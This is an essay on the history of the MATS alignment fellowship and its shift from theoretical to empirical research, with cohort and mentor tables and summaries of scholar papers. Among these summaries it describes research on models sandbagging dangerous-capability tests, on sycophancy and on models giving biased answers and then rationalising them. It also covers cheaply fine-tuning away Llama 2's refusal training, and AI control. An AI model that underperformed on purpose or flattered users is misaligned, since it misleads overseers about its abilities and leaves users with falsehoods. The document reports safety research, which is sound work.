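# MATS and the move of alignment scholars from theory to empirical research

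## What MATS is, and what counts as theory or empirical work

MATS is a research fellowship for newcomers to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Each participant works in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks under a mentor, who is an established researcher. MATS long called its participants "scholars" but mostly calls them "fellows" on its 2026 pages. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group that studies threats to humanity's survival, began the programme in late 2021 as a trial to produce alignment theorists. By 2026 the mentors offered projects in theory, experiments on language models, policy research and protective equipment against engineered pathogens.

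Alignment is a young field, and its researchers disagree about which problems come first. A good programmer or mathematician can learn many of the techniques alone, but will have more trouble judging which experiment or theorem is worth the effort. Abram Demski studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and MATS warns applicants to his stream that someone with deep mathematics and no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are useful. Arthur Conmy, who mentors on interpretability, tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. Because both mentors provide direction to scholars who already have technical skills, they have considerable influence over whether a scholar spends the summer on proofs or on experiments.

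The name has changed too. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), called the initiative's trial "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", where ML stands for machine learning. People knew the programme as SERI MATS while SERI ran it. The MATS announcement for Summer 2025 uses "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", and the ampersand makes theory one of two subjects rather than the subject all the scholars study. MATS became an independent nonprofit in 2024, and *MATS Research*, an Open Philanthropy notice of two grants, distinguishes the organisation (MATS Research) from the programme (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). MATS uses only the initials on its 2026 programme pages, so the 2025 wording is its most recent expansion of them.

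### How the programme runs

Applicants fill in a general form and pick one or more tracks, which are broad research areas such as Empirical or Theory. Each track contains several streams, each made up of one mentor, or a group of mentors with a common agenda, and their scholars. After further tests or written questions, candidates rank the streams they want, mentors interview and rank the candidates, and MATS matches the two sets of rankings.

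The main programme takes 40 hours a week. MATS tells scholars to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, but the amount of contact varies a lot. For Summer 2026, Demski offered an hour alone with each scholar and a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week with the mentor were fairly common. Conmy planned a weekly one-hour group meeting, with fairly frequent extra meetings to check on scholars and deal with matters outside the project. Mentors also differ in how much of the project they decide beforehand. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assigned the direction and let scholars choose the tactics, while Demski and each scholar settled on a topic together by the second week.

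Research managers are MATS staff who meet most scholars and mentors weekly to help with planning and obstacles. MATS introduced them in Winter 2023-24 to replace an earlier coaching service, and had them send structured reports to mentors. Scholars usually write a research plan halfway through the program and present their results at a symposium at the end. They also attend seminars and workshops.

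MATS provides an office, housing, meals and travel. It advertised a stipend of $12,000 for Winter 2024-25, which it said a partner charity would pay, and $15,000 for Summer 2026. The stipend for Winter 2027 is $19,200. The compute budget, which matters mainly to people who run experiments, has grown faster. It was $12,000 per person for Summer 2026. For Winter 2027, MATS advertises up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 a month on technical ones, but its application page lists a flat $24,000, which over three months matches only the non-technical rate.

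Scholars can apply for an extension, which begins about two weeks after the main programme and offers a further 6 to 12 months of funded research with continued mentorship. MATS accepted 72% of applicants from the Winter 2023-24 cohort and has accepted roughly 80% in recent cohorts. The extension affects any count of what scholars produce, because some projects only become papers during it. One large group of empirical mentors told applicants for Summer 2026 that their scholars frequently receive money and mentorship afterwards to finish the project, usually as first or joint first author of a paper.

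### Cohorts since 2021

A cohort is all the scholars in one round. MATS also numbers its cohorts, counting the trial as the first, so Winter 2023-24 is 5.0 and Summer 2026 is 10.0. The figures below come from MATS.

| Cohort | Dates or length | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | late 2021 | not given | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | 5 weeks online, 8 in Berkeley | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 6 weeks online, 2 months in Berkeley | 58 | 17 |
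| Summer 2023 | 5 June to 1 September 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023-24 | early 2024 | 63 | 20 or 23 |
| Summer 2024 | 10 weeks in Berkeley | about 90 | 40 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 6 January to 14 March 2025 | about 80 (expected) | not given |
| Summer 2025 | 16 June to 22 August 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2026 | early 2026 | not given | not given |
| Summer 2026 | June to August 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) |
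| Autumn 2026 | 28 September to 4 December 2026 | not given | not given |

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of scholars. MATS had more than four scholars per mentor in Summer 2022, about three and a half in Winter 2023 (the 2022-23 cohort) and fewer than two in Summer 2025. A single mentor's taste therefore influences a smaller share of each cohort than it once did, though some mentors still take many more scholars than others.

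The table is good for showing trends but poor for exact sums, because several entries are uncertain. For Winter 2023-24, MATS counts 20 mentors, 16 of them new, but it has also named seven returning mentors and 16 new ones, for a total of 23. For Winter 2024-25, MATS gave an expected number of scholars but no final number of mentors; a reader counted 55 mentors on its website. MATS (2025) later put its last two cohorts at about 80 to 90 scholars each, which fits the table. MATS's *Winter 2026* has no figures, and the Summer 2026 figures are plans MATS announced before the round began. The full cohorts up to Summer 2025 add up to about 480 scholars, but MATS's call for Summer 2026 put the total over four years at 446. Some people may have attended twice, or the rounded figures may run high.

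### Conceptual work, empirical work and the areas between

Conceptual work, or theory, is research that mainly produces definitions, arguments or proofs. Empirical work mainly produces experiments on trained models, which are neural networks that have learned from data.

Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and trust are, lies at the conceptual end and is meant to support alignment. MATS's list of papers for Winter 2023-24 includes *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, by Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna. Its results are theorems about whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one setting will also accept shutdown in a similar one. The paper represents each setting as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of states, actions and the chances of moving from one state to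 the next, and defines a distance between two such processes. It proves that, for agents whose behaviour is close to optimal, a small change of setting will not make the agent take longer to shut down. It also gives natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down.

Prosaic alignment assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning. If so, it is reasonable to study current models for problems that advanced AI may have. Meg Tong, a scholar whose work appears in MATS's list for 2022-23, worked with Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which found that five AI assistants would tell users what they already believed, at the expense of the truth, across four kinds of writing task. Human raters contributed to the problem by sometimes preferring a well-written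 sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, and mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the model's computations. Wes Gurnee, another scholar from the 2022-23 list, trained simple classifiers to detect a feature of a text from the activity of only *k* neurons. By setting *k* to 1, he and his co-authors could find single neurons that respond strongly to a particular feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

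Researchers use evaluations, or evals, to test what a model can do or tends to do; the term also covers demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. For *AI Sandbagging*, a Winter 2023-24 project, Teun van der Weij, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to score badly on tests of dangerous capabilities but normally on tests of harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities from anyone without a password. A developer with a reason to understate a model's abilities could do the same, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

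Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this difficulty in a Summer 2024 project on MATS's list. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers, before and after the model had developers' usual training on human feedback. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming. AI control is research on using models safely even if they are misaligned. One example is *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, also from Summer 2024.

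### A rule for classing streams

A stream's class depends on what its scholars mainly produce, not on its topic, its mentor's reputation or the track in which MATS places it. A project is conceptual if its main result would still hold without the experiments, and empirical if its main result is a finding from experiments on trained models. A project is mixed if its result needs both conceptual and empirical work, and a stream is mixed if some of its scholars do one kind and some do the other. The scheme excludes policy, forecasting, biosecurity and field-building, since a policy memo, for example, consists of arguments but is not alignment theory.

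Some projects are conceptual even though they include experiments. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied predictions that influence the event they predict, and proved bounds on how far a forecaster who maximises an expected score will depart from honest belief. They also ran numerical simulations in a toy setting, but the bounds do not depend on them. Raymond Douglas and colleagues trained small models to illustrate two ways in which a predictive model can fail when someone turns it into an agent, but their formal analysis is still the paper's main contribution.

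*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is harder to classify. When developers train a model on human feedback, they reward it according to a score from a learned reward model, which equals true usefulness plus some error. They also penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. The paper proves that if very large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" error), loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high usefulness. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score but are no more useful than the original model. The paper also reports measurements of existing reward models, whose errors were consistent with light tails. The theorem would hold whatever the measurements showed, so the paper counts as conceptual under the rule, although a developer deciding how much to worry today would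 care more about the measurements.

Theory-led interpretability work can be conceptual or mixed. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, among them the scholar Cindy Wu, studied parameters that play no part in a network's computation. They distinguished three ways this happens, argued that networks with separable parts should show more of it, and proposed a way of representing a network that ignores some of it. The paper offers some evidence but consists mostly of argument and definition, so it is conceptual. Jason Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small networks to find the largest of several numbers and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. They compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the mechanism. This project is mixed because its result depends on both the trained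 networks and the proofs.

The rule cannot yet firmly classify ARC's stream. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, ARC asks for a strong mathematical background and describes a theoretically grounded approach to explaining neural networks, which suggests conceptual work. But that cohort began only on 28 September, and the description is evidence only of what ARC intends. Any classification based only on a stream's description is provisional until its scholars publish. Even for older cohorts, MATS lists selected papers, so scholars who published nothing are easy to miss.

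### Three ways the mix can change

MATS calls the mix of agendas it supports in a cohort its research portfolio. The balance between theory and experiment can shift when mentors join, leave, or change methods. Each of these changes has a larger effect when the mentor has many scholars.

New mentors can make up most of a cohort's mentors, as the 16 new ones did in Winter 2023-24 on either count. Mentors who leave sometimes return. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, as a mentor. She did not mentor in Summer 2023 but came back the following winter, when she and her scholar Ali Cataltepe worked on a purely mathematical paper about automata. Her absence left the programme with one fewer theory stream that summer, which could have happened without anyone deciding against theory.

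A change in a mentor's methods is the easiest to overlook, because a count of mentors would not show it. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor of the 2021 trial, which ended with participants explaining and extending existing research posts. He later co-wrote *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, an experimental paper with four scholars among its authors. Neel Nanda changed methods within empirical work. With the Summer 2022 scholar Bilal Chughtai, he reverse-engineered small networks that had learned an operation from abstract algebra. By 2026 he was telling applicants that they could study a model's internals or simply read and edit the reasoning it writes out, whichever suited the problem.

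## Late 2021 to early 2023: a programme for theorists takes on empirical mentors

On 5 December 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) announced that it had spent six weeks testing a programme to get more people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. Ten months later SERI advertised a winter round with 17 mentors, and in that announcement it used the word "theory" only in the programme's name. At least four of the 17 went on to run experiments on neural networks with their scholars.

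### The 2021 trial

To find its first participants, SERI asked the discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course, for recommendations and interviewed the people they named. It paid participants for 10 hours a week over six weeks. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a "distillation and expansion" of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work. A distillation explains someone else's idea more clearly than the original did. Hubinger picked the posts, and participants signed up for the ones that interested them. SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 results between 7 and 17 December.

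Hubinger then judged each piece to decide who would go on to two months of new research. The scholars would work alone or in teams on problems from his list, and SERI hoped to continue beyond the two months if he thought the research was good. SERI invited readers to vote and comment on the posts, and researchers who knew Hubinger could offer to take on a participant.

Rewriting a post is good practice for a theorist. To explain an informal argument well, a participant has to find its assumptions, work out which steps depend on which, and think of examples. Expanding it is harder, because the participant also has to add something the author missed or left open. Hubinger had chosen the original posts, so he was in a good position to tell a real addition from a paraphrase.

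The distillation exercise tested very little experimental skill. Someone could write an excellent distillation without having trained a model, traced a surprising result to a bug, or chosen which measurement to make first. A strong experimenter who wrote badly could also have failed. John Wentworth, who joined as a mentor the following summer, wrote in *MATS Models* (2022) that it is hard to find people with even two of the three skills of theory, experiment and writing. If he was right, a good distillation was also weak evidence that its author could produce new theory. This was a modest problem while every scholar was going to work on Hubinger's list, but a mentor who needed people to run experiments would have wanted a different test.

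Hubinger's scholars apparently kept up the exercise the following summer. Four posts linked to that round are dated 18 July 2022, three days after its online phase was due to end. One of them distils Hubinger's work on "training stories".

### From one mentor to seventeen

In April 2022, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) listed six mentors for the summer: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Scholars would read and discuss an agenda for four weeks, test their fit with a mentor in a two-week "research sprint", and then spend eight weeks in Berkeley.

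The organisers called alignment research pre-paradigmatic, meaning it had not settled on shared questions and methods. They wanted to support many agendas so that the agendas would not all fail for the same reason. This reasoning would have justified adding a different kind of theorist as much as adding an experimenter. Kidd and colleagues still described one-to-one mentoring as the best way to learn alignment theory research, and hoped that shared housing and offices would create a strong community of theorists.

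The organisers also gave mentors a lot of control. Mentor time was the scarcest resource, so each mentor wrote the questions for applicants to their stream, and the organisers preferred losing a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. Mentors could leave the programme at any time. For the first few months, the organisers generally preferred scholars to work on their mentor's agenda rather than their own. Because mentors controlled the application questions and the first research topics, SERI could influence the balance of theory and experiment mainly through its choice of mentors.

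For Winter 2022-23, SERI announced 17 mentors, including four of the six from the summer. It warned that some of the selection questions were hard and advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. Applicants to Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar's stream had to attempt one of two problem sets, and one set began with the task of solving alignment under certain simplifying assumptions. SERI let applicants propose their own research without a mentor, but expected to accept fewer people that way.

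Open Philanthropy also increased its funding, recommending three grants totalling $195,000 for the first round and, a few months later, three more for the second cohort (Summer 2022). The second set totalled $1,008,127 after an update in January 2023. All six grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that was running the programme with SERI. Open Philanthropy described the first round as a two-month programme in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. For the second cohort, it listed talks, workshops, research mentorship and contact with alignment researchers in Berkeley. Neither description mentions theory outside the programme's name, so SERI could bring in experimenters without departing from its funder's stated purpose.

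Stipends made up a large part of the cost. SERI offered each summer scholar $6,000 for the online phases and $16,000 for the research phase, which comes to $682,000 if all 31 scholars completed both. The Long-Term Future Fund, another charitable funder, offered stipends at the same rates for the winter.

### What each mentor offered

The table below classifies mentors by the work they offered scholars at the time. The best evidence is a project that a scholar completed with the mentor. Where there is no such project, the classification is based on the stream's name or the mentor's own research in those years, and a question mark shows that it is doubtful.

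| Mentor | Announced for | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | both rounds | conceptual in summer, mixed (?) in winter | scholars' papers and posts |
| John Wentworth | both rounds | mixed (?) | teams that combined theory and experiment |
| Stuart Armstrong | both rounds | conceptual (?) | own work on how human values extend to new situations |
| Beth Barnes | both rounds | empirical (?) | own work on model evaluations |
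| Leo Gao | summer | empirical (?) | own experiments on language models |
| Alex Gray | summer | unclear | no known scholar project |
| Vanessa Kosoy | winter | conceptual | an agenda of definitions and proofs |
| Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar | winter | conceptual (?) | joint stream on "consequentialist cognition" |
| Andrew Critch | winter | conceptual (?) | own essays on boundaries between agents |
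| Jesse Clifton | winter | conceptual (?) | own work on conflict between AI systems |
| Rebecca Gorman | winter | conceptual (?) | own work with Armstrong |
| Richard Ngo | winter | conceptual (?) | own essays on risks from deep learning |
| Quintin Pope | winter | conceptual (?) | own essays on how training shapes values |
| Victoria Krakovna | winter | conceptual (?) | theorems with scholars a year later |
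| Alex Turner | winter | empirical | scholars' work on a maze-solving network |
| Dan Hendrycks | winter | empirical | a scholar's work on a benchmark |
| Owain Evans | winter | empirical | scholars' work on lie detection |
| Neel Nanda | winter | empirical | a scholar's work on neurons |

The next table counts mentors rather than streams, so Soares and Hebbar count as two. The numbers in brackets show how many cases in each total are doubtful.

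| Round | Conceptual | Mixed | Empirical | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 trial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 1 | 6 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 10 (9) | 2 (2) | 5 (1) | 0 | 17 |

Theorists probably still outnumbered experimenters among the winter mentors, but seven of the eight papers MATS lists for the winter cohort are empirical. The exception is a paper by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues about predictions that affect the outcomes they predict.

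The mentor count may overstate theory, because it classes several people by essays they had written rather than by the work they gave scholars. The paper count probably overstates empirical work, because experiments are easier to turn into conventional papers than half-finished definitions are. The dates are unreliable too. MATS lists two projects for Summer 2022, both empirical, including Jessica Cooper and Matthew Watkins's study of odd fragments of text that make GPT models behave strangely. LessWrong's *MATS Program*, a list of posts about the programme, dates that study to 5 February 2023, in the middle of the winter round. MATS seems to list work under the cohort the researchers attended, even when they published it much later.

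Hubinger's winter stream is hard to classify as conceptual or empirical because his scholars did different kinds of work. MATS's profile of Johannes Treutlein, one of his Summer 2022 scholars, mentions *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Treutlein wrote with Hubinger about the risks of using AI systems that make predictions, and the paper on self-affecting predictions. The second paper proves that, for a yes-or-no question, a payment rule can bring a forecaster's best report as close as one likes to a forecast that stays accurate after publication, provided the forecast has only limited influence on the outcome. No such rule exists in general for questions with three or more possible answers. This work is clearly conceptual, but in the winter Hubinger also mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who published on mechanistic interpretability.

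Barnes is a doubtful case for a different reason. MATS's *Megan Kinniment* describes a Summer 2022 scholar who joined the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, where Barnes worked. This would fit an empirical stream, but MATS does not name Kinniment's mentor, and scholars do not always continue the work they did in the programme.

The four clear empirical cases come from papers that the mentors wrote with winter scholars. Turner, who had spent his doctorate proving theorems about power-seeking, worked with Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and others to study a network that had learned to solve mazes. They found eleven channels, or sets of internal signals, that tracked the goal's location, and could partly redirect the network by altering them. Jonathan Ng worked with Hendrycks and colleagues on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games for measuring how often an AI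 agent seeks power or does harm while pursuing a reward. Three scholars worked with Evans on a lie detector that needs no access to a model's internals. After a suspected lie, it asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions and gives the answers to a simple statistical classifier. The researchers trained it on cases where they had told GPT-3.5 to lie, and it also worked on other models and other kinds of lie.

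### Who took scholars

An announcement lists the people SERI expected to mentor, some of whom may never have had a scholar. In the winter round, only selected scholars moved from online training to Berkeley. Treutlein's profile and Wentworth's account confirm that Hubinger and Wentworth took scholars in the summer. There is good evidence that Hubinger, Wentworth, Turner, Hendrycks, Evans and Nanda took scholars in the winter. Soares and Hebbar at least had someone helping them run their stream during applications.

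MATS counts seven mentors for the summer, one more than SERI had announced by April. The seventh may have been Nanda, who co-wrote a paper with the Summer 2022 scholar Bilal Chughtai, though they could have done that work later. MATS's total of 17 for the winter matches the announcement, but the list of mentors may still have changed if someone withdrew late and was replaced.

### Wentworth's teams and workshops

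Wentworth put his Summer 2022 scholars in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who wrote up the team's work and helped the others put their ideas into words. He reasoned that only a tiny fraction of possible theories are true or useful, so researchers need a lot of information from experiments to find a good one. But a neural network has so many variables that a team without a theory to narrow the search would need an impossible number of experiments. Because few people are good at both theory and experiment, he combined specialists. He also encouraged scholars to try each other's jobs, but the experimentalist had to make sure the code got written.

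He preferred experiments that could answer a question and also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about, because the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit of information. His example was to compute the largest singular values of a matrix in a machine-learning system, which show how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If one value is much larger than the others, most of the information may be passing through a single narrow channel.

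For theory, scholars worked in pairs to turn an intuition into mathematics. One of Wentworth's examples starts with a host who wants ten people to come to a party on the same night. The host has to send all ten the same time and place, or there will be no party. More generally, a system can steer the world into a narrow set of outcomes only if its actions consistently push the same way. To make this precise, the scholar might write P′ for a probability distribution over states of the world in which the party happens, and require that many of the host's actions select outcomes that score near the top on the expected value of log P′(X). The pair then check the formula against the story. If the date of the party can change in the story but not in the formula, the formula is too narrow. Throughout, one partner asks for concrete examples and avoids suggesting ideas, because a suggestion could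 easily replace the other's half-formed idea.

Wentworth ran a more structured course for the winter round. It lasted six weeks and was held online, with four workshops a week of about an hour each. A participant named Rohan described them day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. In the first week, participants had to predict where a metal ball would land after rolling off a toy track and place a cup there in as few attempts as possible. They also listed proposals for alignment, ways each could fail, and ways to repair it. Aditya, Victor, Valerio and David McSharry wrote one of these lists as a shared document, which was an exercise and contained no finished research.

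In the second week, participants ran experiments. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then studied its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's error with respect to its parameters. A large eigenvalue of this matrix corresponds to a direction in which a small change to the parameters quickly increases the error, while an eigenvalue near zero corresponds to a direction in which a small change has little effect on the error. Participants could instead analyse how the network's outputs changed with its parameters. Two days later, they ran more experiments to work out what they had measured. They turned to theory in the fourth week, when they read an essay by Critch on boundaries, wrote their own mathematical definitions of a boundary between an agent and its surroundings and of power or control, and tried to prove a conjecture.

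Rohan did not get far with the experiments, found the work on boundaries useful and fun, and concluded that he preferred theory and writing "at this stage". Wentworth's reply suggests that this preference may have come from missing some mathematics rather than from having a theorist as a mentor. He pointed to a series of linear algebra lectures that covered much of what people had found difficult in the experiment week, but which he had not recorded in time for them. The theory week had problems too. Many participants made an intuitive idea precise but did not claim that anything followed from it, so they had nothing to prove. Wentworth blamed his own instructions.

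Wentworth's experience of recruiting may matter more for the programme as a whole. He thought experimentalists were the easiest to recruit, because a CV with plenty of machine-learning experience is a fairly good sign of ability and ordinary education teaches most of the skills. He found theorists the hardest to recognise, especially since many of them explain their ideas badly. This was his impression, and he gave no figures. But if other mentors had the same trouble, a programme could accept more and more experimentalists even if its staff valued theory as highly as before.

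### Kosoy's mathematical agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's stream had no equivalent of the experimentalist. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a description of her stream from a later round, gives its aim as a mathematical account of general intelligence and of what it means for an AI system to share someone's values. The stream draws on computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing power a learner needs to do well, and algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

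*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out the problems, results so far and next steps in Kosoy's research. It proposes a method, "Physicalist Superimitation", by which an AI system would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. The method uses her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over complete descriptions of the world and can go badly wrong if none of them is correct. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that describes only part of the world, and it plans for the worst case in the rest. A scholar could contribute by proving that such an agent learns well under some condition, or by finding a counterexample.

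Most of the detail about how she taught comes from a year later, when she returned for Winter 2023-24. One person who looked at her application problems that round thought he could write tedious proofs for two of them but had no method for a third. She also lectured to her scholars and published the lectures as *video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda*. The automata paper with Ali Cataltepe, the clearest output from her scholars, is from the later round too. Her first stream may have run differently, but the agenda was the same and its scholars would have needed much the same mathematics.

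Her ideas reached the programme before she was listed as a mentor. *Testing the IBP definition of agent*, a project proposal, appeared on LessWrong on 9 August 2022, during the programme's first full summer. IBP stands for infra-Bayesian physicalism.

### Nanda's interpretability training

Neel Nanda's scholars studied networks that already existed or that they could train quickly. One participant in 2023 described a month of training before the research phase, during which people read papers on the subject they hoped to work on. According to MATS, scholars in the winter cohort also led study groups on mechanistic interpretability and on linear algebra, the subject that had caused trouble in Wentworth's experiment week.

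Wes Gurnee's paper on neurons, written with Nanda and others, is a good example of the stream's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the early layers of a language model represent many features in superposition, using a combination of neurons for each feature so that the network can fit in more features than it has neurons. The middle layers seemed to have neurons devoted to single, higher-level features of the context. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though not for every feature. The method relies on classifiers, which can show that a neuron's activity correlates with a feature, but further tests are needed to show that the model uses the neuron to represent that feature.

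Interpretability could also suit people with a background in pure mathematics. Chughtai's project with Nanda and Lawrence Chan concerned groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members, such as the rotations of a square. Representation theory turns each member of a group into a matrix, so that combining two members becomes multiplying two matrices. The researchers proposed that small networks learn to combine members in this way, and confirmed it by studying the networks' weights and outputs and by disabling parts of the networks. They found mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same solution. All the networks drew on one family of circuits, but which circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. A scholar who knew enough algebra to apply to Kosoy could have used it on a project like this instead, and would have known within weeks whether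 a guess about a network was wrong.

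## Summer 2023: the first public dispute over the research mix

In a retrospective, MATS staff reported that about a third of the final projects in Summer 2023 were evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and about a fifth were mechanistic interpretability. The cohort worked in 12 research areas. A reader of the retrospective complained that the programme was neglecting speculative research, and Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, defended the mix.

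These shares are rough. Rocket, Gil and colleagues' *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* sorted the projects presented at the closing symposium, but some projects fell into several categories and some scholars' work did not appear. Together the two shares come to about 53% of projects, or less if any project counted in both. The rest included theoretical work on agent foundations, but also cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems might avoid conflict, and activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals as it runs.

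### Who the mentors were

Ten of the 15 mentors had also mentored in the winter, and five were new. The list in SERI MATS's April call for applicants was the same except that it had Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, instead of Claudia Shi.

The table classifies the mentors by the same rule as before, with question marks for doubtful cases. The last column shows how many of the 18 papers on MATS's page for the cohort each mentor co-wrote.

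| Mentor | Returning or new | Class | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | returning | empirical | 5 |
| Owain Evans | returning | empirical | 4 |
| Dan Hendrycks | returning | empirical | 3 |
| Lee Sharkey | returning | empirical | 1 |
| Alex Turner | returning | empirical | 0 |
| Evan Hubinger | returning | mixed (?) | 0 |
| John Wentworth | returning | mixed (?) | 0 |
| Jesse Clifton | returning | conceptual (?) | 0 |
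| Vivek Hebbar | returning | conceptual (?) | 0 |
| Victoria Krakovna | returning | conceptual (?) | 0 |
| Ethan Perez | new | empirical | 2 |
| Jeffrey Ladish | new | empirical | 2 |
| Claudia Shi | new | empirical (?) | 0 |
| Janus | new | mixed (?) | 0 |
| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | new | mixed (?) | 0 |

Eight of the 15 mentors were empirical, compared with five of the 17 announced for the winter. This change came more from departures than from arrivals. Of the ten conceptual mentors on the winter list, only Clifton, Hebbar and Krakovna came back, while four of the five empirical ones did. The comparison is not exact because the winter list changed after SERI announced it. MATS counts Sharkey as a returning mentor, but he was not on the announced list.

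Seventeen of the 18 papers are empirical. The other, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, is mixed. It uses experiments to show that pursuing an imperfect measure of success often backfires past a certain point, and proves that a method of stopping early avoids the problem. None of the 15 mentors co-wrote it. A stream with a zero in the table may still have produced work, since Turner and Hubinger both supervised experiments around this time.

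### What the five newcomers added

Perez brought experiments on oversight. In one project, the scholars Dan Valentine and John Hughes worked with Akbir Khan, Perez and others on debate, in which two strong models argue for different answers to a question and a weaker judge picks one. The debaters had information that the judge lacked, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from a baseline of 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, judges picked the right answer more often. This result was uncertain beforehand, because more persuasive debaters could also have become better at defending wrong answers.

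A second project with Perez dealt with models that give biased answers and then rationalise them, for example by agreeing with a user's opinion without admitting that it influenced them. James Chua, Edward Rees, Hunar Batra and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give consistent reasoning with and without one such influence in the prompt. The training reduced that kind of biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and reduced other kinds by an average of 37%.

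Ladish's scholars showed how easily someone could misuse a published model. Meta had trained its Llama 2-Chat models to refuse harmful requests and then released their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade undid most of this safety training in the 13-billion-parameter version for under $200. Lermen and colleagues then did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version with a single graphics processor, reducing its refusal rate on two tests to about 1%. They tested only models available at the time, but warned that the same method would matter more with more capable ones.

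Shi is listed as empirical because her work in those years included a survey of language models' moral choices, but no paper on MATS's list shows what she did with scholars.

Janus and Kees Dupuis contributed ideas further from ordinary machine learning. Janus, who writes only under that name, is known for simulator theory, which holds that a model trained to predict text is more like a simulator that can produce many characters than like a single agent with goals. The prompt selects which characters appear, so a question about what "the model" wants may have a different answer for each of them. The two had also proposed "cyborgism", in which a researcher uses a text-predicting model to generate many continuations of a draft and chooses which to pursue. The person supplies the goals and judgement, so the method might speed up alignment research without requiring a more autonomous AI system.

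Their work is hard to place on a scale from theory to experiment. It produced essays and writing tools and drew on long hours of watching what models do, with few proofs or controlled tests. Neither of them is on the mentor list in MATS's call for the following winter, and neither is Wentworth. Their absence doesn't prove that they didn't mentor, because Kosoy mentored that winter and is also missing from the list.

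### The argument over clear feedback

The reader who objected to the mix drew on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Mentors and funders can easily assess a project with a quick, visible result. If they prefer such projects for that reason, they will neglect work that might matter more but takes years to judge. The reader thought the two shares partly confirmed this worry. When someone asked what shares a programme without the problem would have, the reader guessed half as much or less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations, but was not confident.

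Kidd replied that MATS was mainly a programme for prosaic alignment at the time, so most of its research should be of that kind. His reply indicates that the mix was deliberate, but it does not explain why so much of the work was experimental, because prosaic alignment is an assumption about how people will build advanced AI, not a research method. Hubinger's 2021 reading list, for example, was largely about systems that machine learning might produce, and his first scholars studied it without training any models.

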